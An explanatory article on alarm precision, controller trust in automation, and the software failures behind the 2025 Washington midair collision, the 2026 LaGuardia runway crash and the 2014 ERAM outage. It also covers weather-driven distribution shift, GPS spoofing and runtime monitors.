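Researchers usually test anomaly detectors on data with many anomalies. In real traffic, almost every flight is normal, so most of the same detector's alarms may be false.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 10,000 has a real emergency, and that a detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. In a million flights, it would catch 99 of the 100 emergencies, miss one, and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal flights.

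precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098, or about 1%

The alarm is still informative, because the chance of an emergency is about 1 in 100 when it sounds, up from 1 in 10,000. But a controller who assumes every alarm is false will be right about 99 times out of 100.

Better detection hardly changes this. If the detector caught all 100 emergencies, precision would still be about 1%. The general formula shows why:

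precision = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of flights with an emergency, d is the share of emergencies that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal flights that set off a false alarm. Because p is tiny, f must be about as small for there to be as many true alarms as false ones.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million flights | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
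| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 91% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before half of the alarms are true. The best detector in Ngamboé and colleagues' tests had a rate of 180 in 10,000 (0.018). If that rate applied to each flight, a million flights would produce nearly 18,000 false alarms.

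It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to each flight or to each check. A detector that examines a two-hour flight every 12 seconds makes 600 checks. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 6% of normal flights will set off at least one false alarm.

Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring two detectors to agree. If each wrongly flags 1% of normal flights and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same normal flight only once in 10,000 flights, and together they will still catch about 98% of emergencies. In practice the errors are often related. For example, two detectors that use an aircraft's ADS-B position will probably both go wrong when its satellite receiver does.

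Alarms with low precision can add little work if there are few of them. In the original example, a controller who handles 200 flights a shift would get about two false alarms per shift, and might need only a glance at the screen to dismiss each one. But a true alarm would come about once in 50 shifts, after roughly a hundred false ones, and by then the controller may have stopped looking carefully.

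### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true ones?

In the "cry wolf" effect, people who have heard many false alarms respond late to a true one or don't respond at all. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect at en-route centers. They used aircraft tracks and alert data from around 495 conflict alerts to sort the alerts into true and false, and checked how controllers responded to each. They classed 45% as false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

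Controllers at the centers with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that false alerts led them to ignore true ones or respond late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. In a companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), most of the same researchers analyzed 497 alerts, 47% of them false, and found no link between a facility's rate of false alerts and losses of separation.

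This evidence is strong in one respect, because it comes from controllers at work rather than laboratory volunteers. But more than half of these alerts were true, which puts the centers near the third row of the table. The evidence doesn't show that controllers would respond as well to a detector whose alarms are true 1% of the time.

At least one working system has had alarms that bad. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on 315 short-term conflict alerts in the upper airspace of Western Africa over 11 months. Experts who reviewed the alerts judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false, though the abstract gives the figure as 99.9%. That is about one alert a day, with a true one every five or six months. Controllers there also use other tools to anticipate conflicts, including one that checks whether aircraft are keeping to their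 cleared altitude. The paper warns that frequent false alerts may lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound, but the count of false alerts doesn't show that this has happened.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports cry-wolf behaviour in a laboratory experiment. Student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the researchers made the display more prone to false alerts, the students complied with it less and got better at the tracking task. Ignoring an unreliable alarm leaves more attention for other tasks.

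The two results may differ because the students depended on the display to find conflicts, whereas controllers are already watching the aircraft and may have seen the problem first. For the same reason, many correct alerts are useless to controllers. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts, 44% of conflict alerts nearer airports, and 91% of en-route minimum safe altitude warnings were nuisance alerts.

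In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives a higher range of 81–87% for conflict alerts. The two estimates probably differ in what they count. The NTSB drew on *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), which analyzed 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Near airports, 44% of alerts got no response, and when controllers did act, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Together, these two groups make up about 81% of alerts near airports. For en-route alerts, 62% got no response, and the same calculation gives about 87%.

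### The January 2025 collision near Washington

The NTSB quoted those figures in its final report on the collision near Reagan National Airport that killed 67 people. In that case the conflict alert was neither false nor a nuisance.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching the airport from the south with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River on a published helicopter route, for a pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to give the helicopters their own controller. He used a separate radio frequency for each group, so the two crews could hear him but not each other.

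About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures between arrivals. They agreed. The approach to runway 33 passes close to the helicopter route.

Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the airliner, then 6.5 nautical miles away, was "circling" to runway 33. The crew didn't hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot keeps clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller approved. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

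The conflict alert then sounded 26 seconds before impact. The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart at that moment, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the board by Brian Soper, who led the NTSB's air traffic control group.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert sounds in the tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight. At about the same time, the airliner's collision avoidance equipment announces "Traffic. Traffic." |
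| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. The aircraft are 0.84 nautical miles apart. |
| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot to come left, and guesses that this is why the controller called. |
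| 1 | The airliner's crew see the helicopter and pull up. |

The controller reacted quickly compared with those in research cited by the NTSB, where expert tower controllers' average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event. He spoke to the helicopter about six seconds after the alert, having just finished with another helicopter, and later recalled noticing the conflict in his own scan of the traffic.

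But he asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert, which FAA rules call for when aircraft are dangerously close. In an alert, a controller gives the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend that ends with the word "immediately". The NTSB concluded that if he had given either crew a safety alert, they could have acted in time. An alert takes more thought than a question, since the controller has to work out a bearing, a distance and a manoeuvre. He had 12 aircraft on his frequencies by then, and he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

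An order to either crew would have been enough, and an order to the airliner would not have depended on the helicopter's radio reception. The controller never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He said he had meant to come back to them but was busy with other tasks.

He also had reason to think the situation was under control, because a pilot had told him so. Helicopter crews around Washington routinely used visual separation, and it had nearly always worked. The NTSB found that this routine use made it harder for controllers to notice when visual separation was failing. Some helicopter pilots had become used to reporting traffic in sight before they had found it.

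The alert did little to change his mind. The software uses three methods to find conflicts, some based on where aircraft are predicted to go and others on where they are now. All three produce the same sound, flashing letters and list entry, so an alert for two aircraft about to collide looks like one for two aircraft that are already diverging. Controllers at the airport said they often got alerts for diverging aircraft. Investigators could hear the alert behind 18 of the controller's radio calls from the 30 minutes before the accident. Some alerts lasted through several calls, but display data show five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes alone.

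Katherine Wilson, who led the NTSB's human performance group, listed desensitization as a concern in her presentation to the board (2026). The controller did respond to the alert, but hearing so many that needed no action may have made asking a question seem like enough. Investigators can't prove that, so it is hard to know how much desensitization mattered here.

The alert detected the danger correctly, but the diagnosis failed. Two aircraft were converging because the helicopter crew were watching a different airplane, which the tower's software had no way to discover. The controller's question was a reasonable check, but it used up several of the remaining seconds, and the instructor's confident answer was wrong. The assistant controller heard the alert while writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor, who had been in that position for over two hours, didn't remember it sounding.

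The NTSB put most of the blame on other factors: the FAA placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, the agency failed to review the route or act on earlier warnings, and the whole system relied too much on visual separation. Other causes included the tower team's high workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet low.

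The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect how severe a conflict is, and then train controllers on the improved system. An FAA manager had testified that available software could use different colours or sounds for the three methods that trigger alerts. That would help, but time and distance to the closest point of approach would be better measures of severity than the triggering method.

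The airliner's cockpit equipment warned of traffic, but it doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground, where such instructions could be dangerous. In the NTSB's simulations of this accident, the newer ACAS X equipment with a lower altitude limit for such instructions would have told the airliner's crew to manoeuvre, and cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The board asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit would be safe.

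### When the software is usually right

A detector with few false alarms also causes a problem, because people stop checking what it covers. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when none does). False alarms reduce compliance. Misses should reduce reliance, but if they are very rare, people may not have seen one before the detector misses something serious.

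*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two simulator experiments with experienced controllers. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share the job of keeping aircraft apart. The controllers had an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

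That result comes from a single conflict, which is a common weakness of such experiments. People become suspicious once they have seen an aid fail, so researchers can surprise each person only once or twice. Still, the two experiments together suggest that an aid that reduces workload on ordinary days may also reduce the checking that would reveal its mistakes.

More automation may make it harder for controllers to catch what the system misses. According to General Aviation News (2009), a researcher named Sethumadhavan trained 72 volunteers to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used more of it were less able to detect collisions. She explained that people become overly reliant on automation and then find it hard to take back control. The size of the effect may not carry over to professionals using real systems.

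Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, argues that automation helps while it is correct, but the more it does, the worse people cope when it fails. This doesn't always hold, and it depends heavily on which tasks the software takes over. For instance, a reliable tool that only highlights conflicts can help a controller notice that a second tool, which resolves them, has stopped working. If the highlighting fails as well, controllers can be worse off than without it, because they have learned to look where it points.

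### How long does it take to take over?

Several European projects would go further and let software control some aircraft. *Automation roadmap*, from the EU's air traffic research partnership, SESAR Joint Undertaking, describes a stage called "safeguarder", in which the system runs on its own under human supervision. When the system risks leaving the conditions it was designed for, it suggests returning to a lower level of automation, with more work for the human.

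There is no accepted figure for how long a controller needs to take over from automation. Diedrich (2026), in *Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen* (roughly, "procedures for stepping down from high levels of automation"), examines how a digital controller developed by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, should return an aircraft to a human if the software exceeds its limits. Diedrich asks in what order the steps should happen and how much lead time to expect, so these were still design questions in January 2026. One gap the EHRA research project is meant to fill is the lack of standard measures of human performance and safety, according to its description in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research.

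A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Assume that a controller needs 60 seconds to understand the situation and 15 to give an instruction and hear it read back, and that the aircraft needs another 30 to turn far enough. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so the gap between them shrinks by 28 miles in those 105 seconds. To keep them five miles apart, the handover must begin when they are at least 33 miles apart. A short-term conflict alert, which looks ahead a couple of minutes at most, would leave almost no margin.

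The handover is also likely to come at a bad time, because software tends to reach its limits when traffic is heavy, weather is moving or data is failing, which is also when a human would find the traffic hardest to understand. A controller who gets ten aircraft at once and needs 15 seconds to understand each will need two and a half minutes to understand them all. The software also has to detect early that it is approaching a limit, which is itself an anomaly detection problem.

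One option is to automate only some of the flights. In the *Flight-Based Control Allocation* experiment, controllers began with some flights assigned to automation and others to themselves, and could delegate more or take any back at any time. This keeps controllers working, and a takeover may involve only one or two aircraft. However, controllers still have to understand what the automated flights will do, because those flights share the airspace with the ones they control by hand.

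Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues take a different approach in a 2026 paper on CODA, a digital assistant for controllers. CODA uses adaptive automation, in which the amount of help changes with demand. This is meant to help controllers cope with busy periods while staying engaged, aware of the situation and in charge. But each change is also a small handover that the controller has to notice.

### Is the controller a good backstop?

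There is more reason to rely on controllers than these experiments suggest. Allendoerfer's and Wickens's field data both show that controllers often act before the conflict alert activates. Controllers also know what they have told each pilot, even when nobody has typed it into the computer. And they can respond sensibly to something they have never seen. In the November 2026 ground stop, for example, people acted on the failing signals without knowing the cause.

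People are most valuable as a backstop when their mistakes differ from the software's. Suppose the software misses one emergency in 100, and a controller working alone would miss one in ten. If these misses are unrelated, both will miss only one emergency in 1,000. But if an equally skilled controller has come to rely on the software, and is looking elsewhere during eight out of ten of the emergencies it misses, both will miss eight in 1,000.

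In the earlier example, the detector missed one emergency per million flights. A controller who handles 200 flights a shift would encounter one such miss every 5,000 shifts on average, or more than 20 years of work, and so would get little practice at catching them. People struggle to stay alert for something that rare. The NTSB cites a simulation in which people who had been on the task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude.

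Controllers who no longer separate aircraft by hand on quiet days will also be less skilled at it when something goes wrong. Regular simulator training can slow this decline, and the NTSB wants more of it for other reasons. But instructors tend to rehearse failures that someone has already anticipated.

Planners may also be tempted to use the safety benefit to justify having fewer controllers. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents a digital radar controller that would support single-controller operations, partly in response to staff shortages. A second person can catch what the software misses. The Washington case shows that this isn't guaranteed, since an assistant and a supervisor were both in the tower, but it would be inconsistent to rely on controllers as backup while removing one of the two.

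So controllers are probably reliable at catching errors they would come across in work they still do, such as a wrong altitude on a flight they are talking to, but not errors in a task they have handed over completely. An operator that claims human oversight as a safety measure should therefore be able to show which tasks its controllers still perform.

### Designs that help

The most obvious improvement is to grade the alerts. A system could show a quiet mark for anything unusual and sound a loud alarm only in the few cases with strong evidence of danger. Using the earlier table, the mark might have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 and the alarm a rate of 1 in 10,000, so that about half of the loud alarms are true. However, the loud alarm will miss some emergencies that only the mark picks up.

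Researchers disagree about how much else to change. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended changing both how alerts are calculated and how they are presented, 19 years before the NTSB asked for something similar. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the calculations substantially. They suggested that the system could instead give more help with conflicts that are hard to picture, because controllers depended on the alerts more in those cases but complied with them less. Both positions support better presentation, and after the Washington collision it is difficult to defend using the same sound for every alert.

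An alert can also state its reason. A controller can verify "600 feet below cleared altitude" in a second, but "anomaly score 0.94" gives them nothing to check. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control, which runs Austria's air traffic control, makes a similar argument in an article from CANSO, the industry's trade body. She says automation should give people time and clarity, and wants it to show its assumptions and its confidence in the data, for example when a radar is degraded, so that supervisors know when to override it. The explanation has to be short, though, because a paragraph of reasons would distract a controller with 26 seconds left.

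Results from the CODA trials support this up to a point. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) reports that in tests with human controllers, the assistant measurably reduced conflicts during peak traffic. It slightly improved efficiency and had no measurable effect on how much traffic the airspace could handle. According to Bonelli, how well people and software worked together depended on trust that matched the system's real ability, behaviour that adapted to the situation, and efficient explanations. The safety result he reports, that CODA "maintained safety in normal conditions", doesn't show how controllers cope when the assistant is wrong.

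The third idea is to make the software solve problems the way the controller would. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explored whether controllers are more likely to accept automation that matches their own style. For example, one controller may prefer to turn the slower aircraft behind the faster one, while another would change an altitude. Both solutions are safe, but advice that differs from the controller's own plan takes longer to check and may look like a mistake.

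MAHALO, a later EU-funded project, applied this to machine learning. Its researchers trained software on individual controllers' solutions to conflicts, so it could offer advice in the same style. In simulations with controllers, they varied how closely the advice matched each controller's style and how much explanation came with it.

It makes sense to test explanations and familiar-looking advice together because they can have opposite effects. An explanation encourages controllers to examine the advice, but they may only glance at familiar-looking advice before accepting it. Software trained on one controller's decisions can also copy that person's blind spots, and then both will miss the same conflicts. A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the advice is good or controllers are failing to check it. A better test would include some wrong advice and count how often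 controllers reject it.

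## Why does automation fail on unusual traffic, weather or data?

In the 2025 Washington collision, the tower's conflict alert sounded, but people had trouble using it. Fourteen months later, at LaGuardia Airport in New York, no alert sounded when a fire truck drove into the path of a landing airliner.

Failures like the one at LaGuardia usually start with an assumption about the input. In conventional software, a programmer builds in the assumption, often without writing it down. In machine learning, the assumption is that new data will resemble the training data. Unusual situations often break these assumptions. The two best-documented failures described here involved conventional software, but this doesn't show that machine learning is safer, because control rooms have used far less of it.

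### Missing sensor data at LaGuardia

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines data from a ground radar, ADS-B and transponders into a map of the aircraft and vehicles on the airfield. It can also locate a transponder by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers (multilateration). Like the other safety nets, the software uses fixed rules, and it sounds an alarm in the tower if it predicts a collision on a runway.

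According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the events of 22 March 2026 began with another aircraft, whose crew had abandoned two takeoffs and declared an emergency near a terminal at 11:31 p.m. Seven vehicles, including four fire trucks, responded and gathered on taxiway D, where they needed to cross runway 4. Two controllers were on duty, the usual number for that shift. One was coordinating the emergency, so the other was talking to both landing aircraft and ground traffic, on two frequencies.

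The crew of the vehicle that was supposed to lead the group called the tower, but another transmission blocked the call. They tried again 34 seconds later, then arranged for a fire truck called Truck 1 to make the request. Truck 1 moved to the front. The controller had already cleared an Air Canada Express flight from Montreal, with 76 people on board, to land on runway 4. Almost two minutes later, he cleared "Truck 1 and company" to cross the same runway.

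| Seconds before impact (approx.) | Airliner | Truck 1 | Red lights at the runway entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.2 nautical miles from taxiway D, 287 feet up | Stopped 460 feet from the runway | Come on |
| 20 | 4,400 feet away, 130 feet up | Receives clearance to cross | On |
| 17 | 3,700 feet away, 87 feet up | Crew read back the clearance and start moving | On |
| 12 | 2,550 feet away, 30 feet up | Speeding up | On |
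| 7 | Touches down 1,450 feet away | Past the line where vehicles must hold, at 24 mph | On |
| 4 | Braking | Just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph | On |
| 3 | Braking | Reaching the edge of the runway | Go out |
| 2 | 400 feet away, at 106 knots | Entering the runway at 30 mph | Off |

The airliner's last recorded speed was 90 knots. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

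None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so ASDE-X had to track them by radar alone. They were standing close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating, so the software could not form a high-confidence track for any of them. Around the time of the accident, it displayed two radar targets on the taxiway instead of seven, and AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that the display showed neither moving onto the runway. Without a reliable track for Truck 1 to compare with the airliner's, the software predicted no conflict.

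Merging returns can make parked vehicles appear to move. Suppose two stationary trucks are 40 feet apart, and the radar sometimes detects both and sometimes only one object halfway between them. If this changes from one second to the next, each truck appears to jump 20 feet, which implies a speed of about 14 mph. The software then can't distinguish a parked truck from one that is driving off. Developers could make it issue alerts for such doubtful tracks, but then parked vehicles would set off false alarms every time they gathered near a busy runway. Requiring high confidence before an alert avoids those false alarms but can cause a miss like this one.

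The miss was also hard to notice, because ASDE-X is silent both when two tracks are clear of each other and when one of the tracks doesn't exist.

#### The lights that did work

The red runway entrance lights get their data from the same system, but they came on correctly because they depend only on the aircraft's track. As an aircraft approaches to land, the system turns on the lights at every equipped taxiway along the runway, whether or not anything is waiting there. At taxiway D they came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross.

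The truck's crew therefore had permission by radio, but the lights ahead of them were red. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Collision at LaGuardia Airport Spotlights Longstanding Concerns Over Runway Safety* (2026), these lights work independently of the controller's instructions to signal whether it is safe to enter a runway. The NTSB has not yet explained why the crew drove past them.

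The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed. The system turns off each set two to three seconds before the aircraft reaches that intersection, presumably so that waiting traffic can cross promptly after it has passed. This is reasonable for a vehicle stopped at the line, but a truck already moving at 30 mph covers 44 feet a second, so it can enter the runway after the lights go out and before the aircraft has passed.

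The truck also carried a tablet that displayed aircraft and vehicles and could alert its crew when they approached a runway, but it could not warn of a collision.

#### Would an alert have been enough?

The controller tried to stop the truck 9 to 12 seconds before impact, right after giving an instruction to another aircraft. The truck's turret operator told investigators he heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know who it was for. He didn't realise it was for them until he heard the truck's callsign, and by then they had entered the runway.

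The truck began to move only 17 seconds before impact, so an alarm based on its movement could have given the controller a few extra seconds at most. Those seconds might still have mattered, and he might also have used them to tell the airliner's crew to abandon the landing. The NTSB's timeline lists no instruction to the crew after the landing clearance.

A check on the clearance itself could have come earlier. When the controller cleared the truck to cross, ASDE-X had a good track of an airliner about 20 seconds away. Software that transcribes radio calls, like the monitor Luvini and colleagues built, could in principle compare the clearance with that track without locating the truck. It would have to be more reliable than their faster model, which missed 4 of 12 violations.

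Transponders are the simpler remedy because they identify and locate each vehicle even when radar merges several of them. The FAA had recommended them before the accident and sent airports a notice about them ten months earlier, *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters* (2025), but didn't require them. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) announced $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or about $8,700 each. The truck at LaGuardia belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which decided in April to equip emergency vehicles at its three major airports (Shipkowski, 2026, *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia*).

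Of the 35 airports with ASDE-X, 26 said they already used at least some vehicle transponders, according to CBS News' *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*. Boston, Milwaukee and Denver also require any truck without one to get permission before going near a runway, so that staff can watch it closely. This is a sensible way to handle a known blind spot. Investigators have not said whether a transponder would have prevented the collision.

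Despite this failure, ASDE-X has worked in other cases. In August 2023 its alarm alerted controllers to a private jet and a Southwest airliner in San Diego, which missed each other by less than 100 feet. WTOP News' *What to know about the safety system that failed* (2026) reports that the NTSB credited the alarm with preventing that collision. But the aircraft in those successes normally carry transponders, so a record built mostly on them is weak evidence of how the system handles a cluster of seven vehicles without transponders.

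The investigation is still open, and the final report may give more weight to staffing. A government source has since confirmed that two controllers left early that night, according to CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*.

### A flight plan outside the design

On 30 April 2014, a U-2 spy plane on a training flight caused the main computer system at the Los Angeles en-route center to fail. The system, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), is conventional software that tracks high-altitude aircraft and processes their flight plans.

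The U-2 was flying at about 60,000 feet under visual flight rules, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by looking out. Most flights under these rules are low, and according to an FAA statement quoted by Time, the software "interpreted the flight as a more typical low-altitude operation" and began to process a route below 10,000 feet. In the FAA's account, the software then tried to calculate how to keep the U-2 away from all the lower traffic along that route. CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic* reports that this used so much memory that it interrupted the software's other work on flights.

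Unnamed insiders gave Reuters a somewhat different account, carried by Carrier Management (2014). They said the flight plan contained no altitude and a controller entered the usual 60,000 feet, but the software still began to consider every altitude from the ground up. The plan was also unusually complex because the aircraft would enter and leave the Los Angeles area several times, which brought the plan close to the system's data limit for a single flight. The software exceeded the limit, restarted, and failed again.

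The two accounts differ on which altitudes the software checked, but in both, it checked for conflicts at altitudes where the U-2 was not flying. The FAA's fix, which required an altitude in every flight plan and added memory, is consistent with both.

Such a search can grow greatly when an aircraft's altitude is unknown and its route crosses the same area repeatedly. Suppose the software checks altitudes in steps of 1,000 feet. An aircraft with a known altitude needs one check for each part of its route, while one that might be anywhere between the ground and 60,000 feet needs about 60. If the second aircraft also passes through the area five times instead of once, it needs about 300 times as many checks as the first, and each check may involve many other flights.

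The U-2 was miles above the airliners and endangered no one, but the software's response to it was dangerous because it took away a tool that controllers needed for every other flight. Controllers switched to a backup to see the aircraft already in the air, and passed flight details to neighbouring centers by telephone. Flights bound for southern California stayed on the ground across the country. At Los Angeles International Airport alone, officials counted 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA* (2014). Nate Pair, who represented the center's controllers in their union, said the system was running again after 46 minutes.

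This failure was safer in one respect than the one at LaGuardia, because everybody noticed it. Controllers can switch to a backup when a screen fails, but they have no reason to when the screen looks normal and one alert is missing.

Jeff Moss, a security expert, told Reuters that testers should enter extreme values, such as minus one foot or a million feet, wherever a person can type a number. That is good practice, but it might not have caught this problem, because according to the insiders the failure required a complex route, an altitude problem and a controller's entry, all in the same flight.

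Combinations like that are hard to test because there are so many. If a flight plan had 20 fields and each could hold 10 kinds of value, there would be 200 single values to try, 19,000 combinations of two values from different fields, and 1.14 million combinations of three. Testers can cover several combinations with each flight plan, but they will eventually have to decide which ones are plausible, and they could easily leave out a rare military flight.

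The FAA said it was confident its changes would prevent this problem and similar ones. In August 2015, ERAM had another serious failure, this time because a software tool at controllers' workstations overloaded the system's memory. The failure disrupted thousands of flights over several days. The UK's flight-plan failure of 2023 also began with a single unusual plan. A better design would reject or set aside a plan it can't process and keep working on the others.

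### Weather changes several inputs at once

A missing transponder is one fault in one kind of data. A storm can disturb traffic, workload and data together.

A line of thunderstorms may block the usual arrival routes to a large airport. Pilots ask to fly around the storms, and flights from several routes squeeze through the same gap. A detector that learned from past flights now finds many aircraft far from their usual paths. Controllers also spend more time on the radio handling these requests, so they have less time to type their instructions into the computer. The software then has a poorer record of what pilots have been told to do while many of them are flying unusual routes.

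The weather data also goes out of date. If a storm moves at 40 knots and the picture is 15 minutes old, the storm is 10 nautical miles from where the display shows it. A gap between two storms may have closed in that time. This is roughly what happened to the 19 flights that diverted from Reagan National.

A better forecast from SMART, the FAA's machine-learning planning tool, might have helped those flights. But a model that uses outdated weather data will plan routes around a storm's old position, even if it has been trained well.

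#### When the training data stops being representative

A storm can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the inputs are new, such as aircraft in places where they rarely appeared in the training data. In other cases the inputs resemble the training data but lead to a different result.

The collapse of air traffic in spring 2020, during the pandemic, could produce the second kind. Suppose controllers used to make departures from one airport level off at 24,000 feet because a busy route crossed above them. With that route almost empty, they could let the same flights climb without stopping. A model trained on 2019 data would still predict the level-off and treat the uninterrupted climb as an anomaly, although there was less traffic to collide with.

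A single average score can hide such failures. Imagine a model that predicts arrival times with an average error of 2 minutes on ordinary days and 20 minutes on storm days. If storms affect 5% of flights, its overall average error is:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 minutes

The model is of little use on the days when planners need it most, even though its result looks good. The same can happen with false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of flights on ordinary days and 30% in storms, a controller who handles 200 flights a shift gets about two false alarms on an ordinary day and 60 on a stormy one.

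Measurements of such losses are harder to find than good overall scores, and none of the detection studies described earlier compared seasons. The nearest measurement comes from Ngamboé and colleagues, who tested their models on an attack missing from the training data. Their best model fell short of a perfect F1 score by about eight times as much on this attack as on the attacks it had trained on.

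A useful test of how a model handles weather would keep whole storms out of the training data. If researchers instead assign flights to the training and test sets at random, flights from the same storm will end up in both. The model can then learn how traffic moved around that storm, and its test score will be weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

### False positions that look precise

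A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and calculates its position from the differences. The signals are very weak when they reach the aircraft, so they are easy to jam. A jammed receiver loses its position, which is a visible failure. Spoofed signals carry false timing, so the aircraft calculates and broadcasts a position that is wrong but looks valid.

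Tracking software can make the problem worse. When two sensors disagree, a common method weights each position by 1 ÷ error², so the more precise sensor counts more. This works on ordinary days. If the typical error is 0.05 nautical miles for ADS-B and 0.25 for radar, ADS-B gets 25 times the weight. But if a spoofer then moves the ADS-B position by 5 miles while the radar position stays correct, the combined position moves by 25/26 of that distance, or 4.8 miles. The aircraft's symbol could be wrong by almost the whole separation minimum.

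This failure of conventional software also comes from an assumption, in this case that both sensors make only small, random errors. The weights are wrong if someone is deliberately changing one of the positions.

The remedy is to compare the radar and ADS-B positions before combining them. Radar measures distance and direction from the ground, so false satellite signals don't affect it. The software has to adjust both positions to the same moment, because an airliner at 480 knots travels 1.6 nautical miles during one 12-second turn of a long-range radar. If the positions still differ by more than normal errors can explain, the software should stop using the ADS-B position and warn the controller. Multilateration gives another independent check because it calculates the aircraft's position from the times its signal reaches ground receivers, not from the position in the message.

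Comparing an aircraft's reported position with radar takes longer to expose an attack that changes the position slowly. If the software tolerates a difference of 1 mile and the false position drifts by 0.1 miles a minute, it won't raise a warning for ten minutes. A smaller tolerance would expose the attack sooner but produce more false alarms. Over oceans and in remote areas, there may be no radar to compare with.

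The quality indicators that aircraft broadcast cannot replace this comparison, because they nearly always stayed high during the interference that Park and colleagues studied around South Korea in the winter of 2025–26. A tracker that weighted positions by those indicators would have kept giving high weight to wrong ones.

Some aircraft in the area affected by that interference showed no anomaly, so one normal aircraft isn't enough to establish that the signal is safe for the next. A monitor should compare many aircraft and keep checking each one separately.

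Pilots have also reported interference near the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. The number of reports may not reflect how widespread the interference is, because jamming, spoofing and a broken receiver can look alike from the cockpit, and one transmitter can affect dozens of flights.

### Can software detect unfamiliar input?

A runtime monitor is a separate check on an AI system in use. It flags inputs the AI should not be trusted to handle and outputs that should not be trusted. If the monitor worked perfectly, the AI would need to handle only familiar situations and could return the rest to a person.

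The simplest monitor checks whether each value is within its range in the training data. It would catch an altitude of a million feet, but it would miss a jet flying at 450 knots close to the ground if the training data includes jets at that speed and other aircraft at that height.

#### Distance from the training data

A better monitor measures how far a whole situation is from those in the training data. Let a and b be an aircraft's altitude and speed, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. If r is the correlation between them, a common measure of distance, the Mahalanobis distance D, is given by:

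D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

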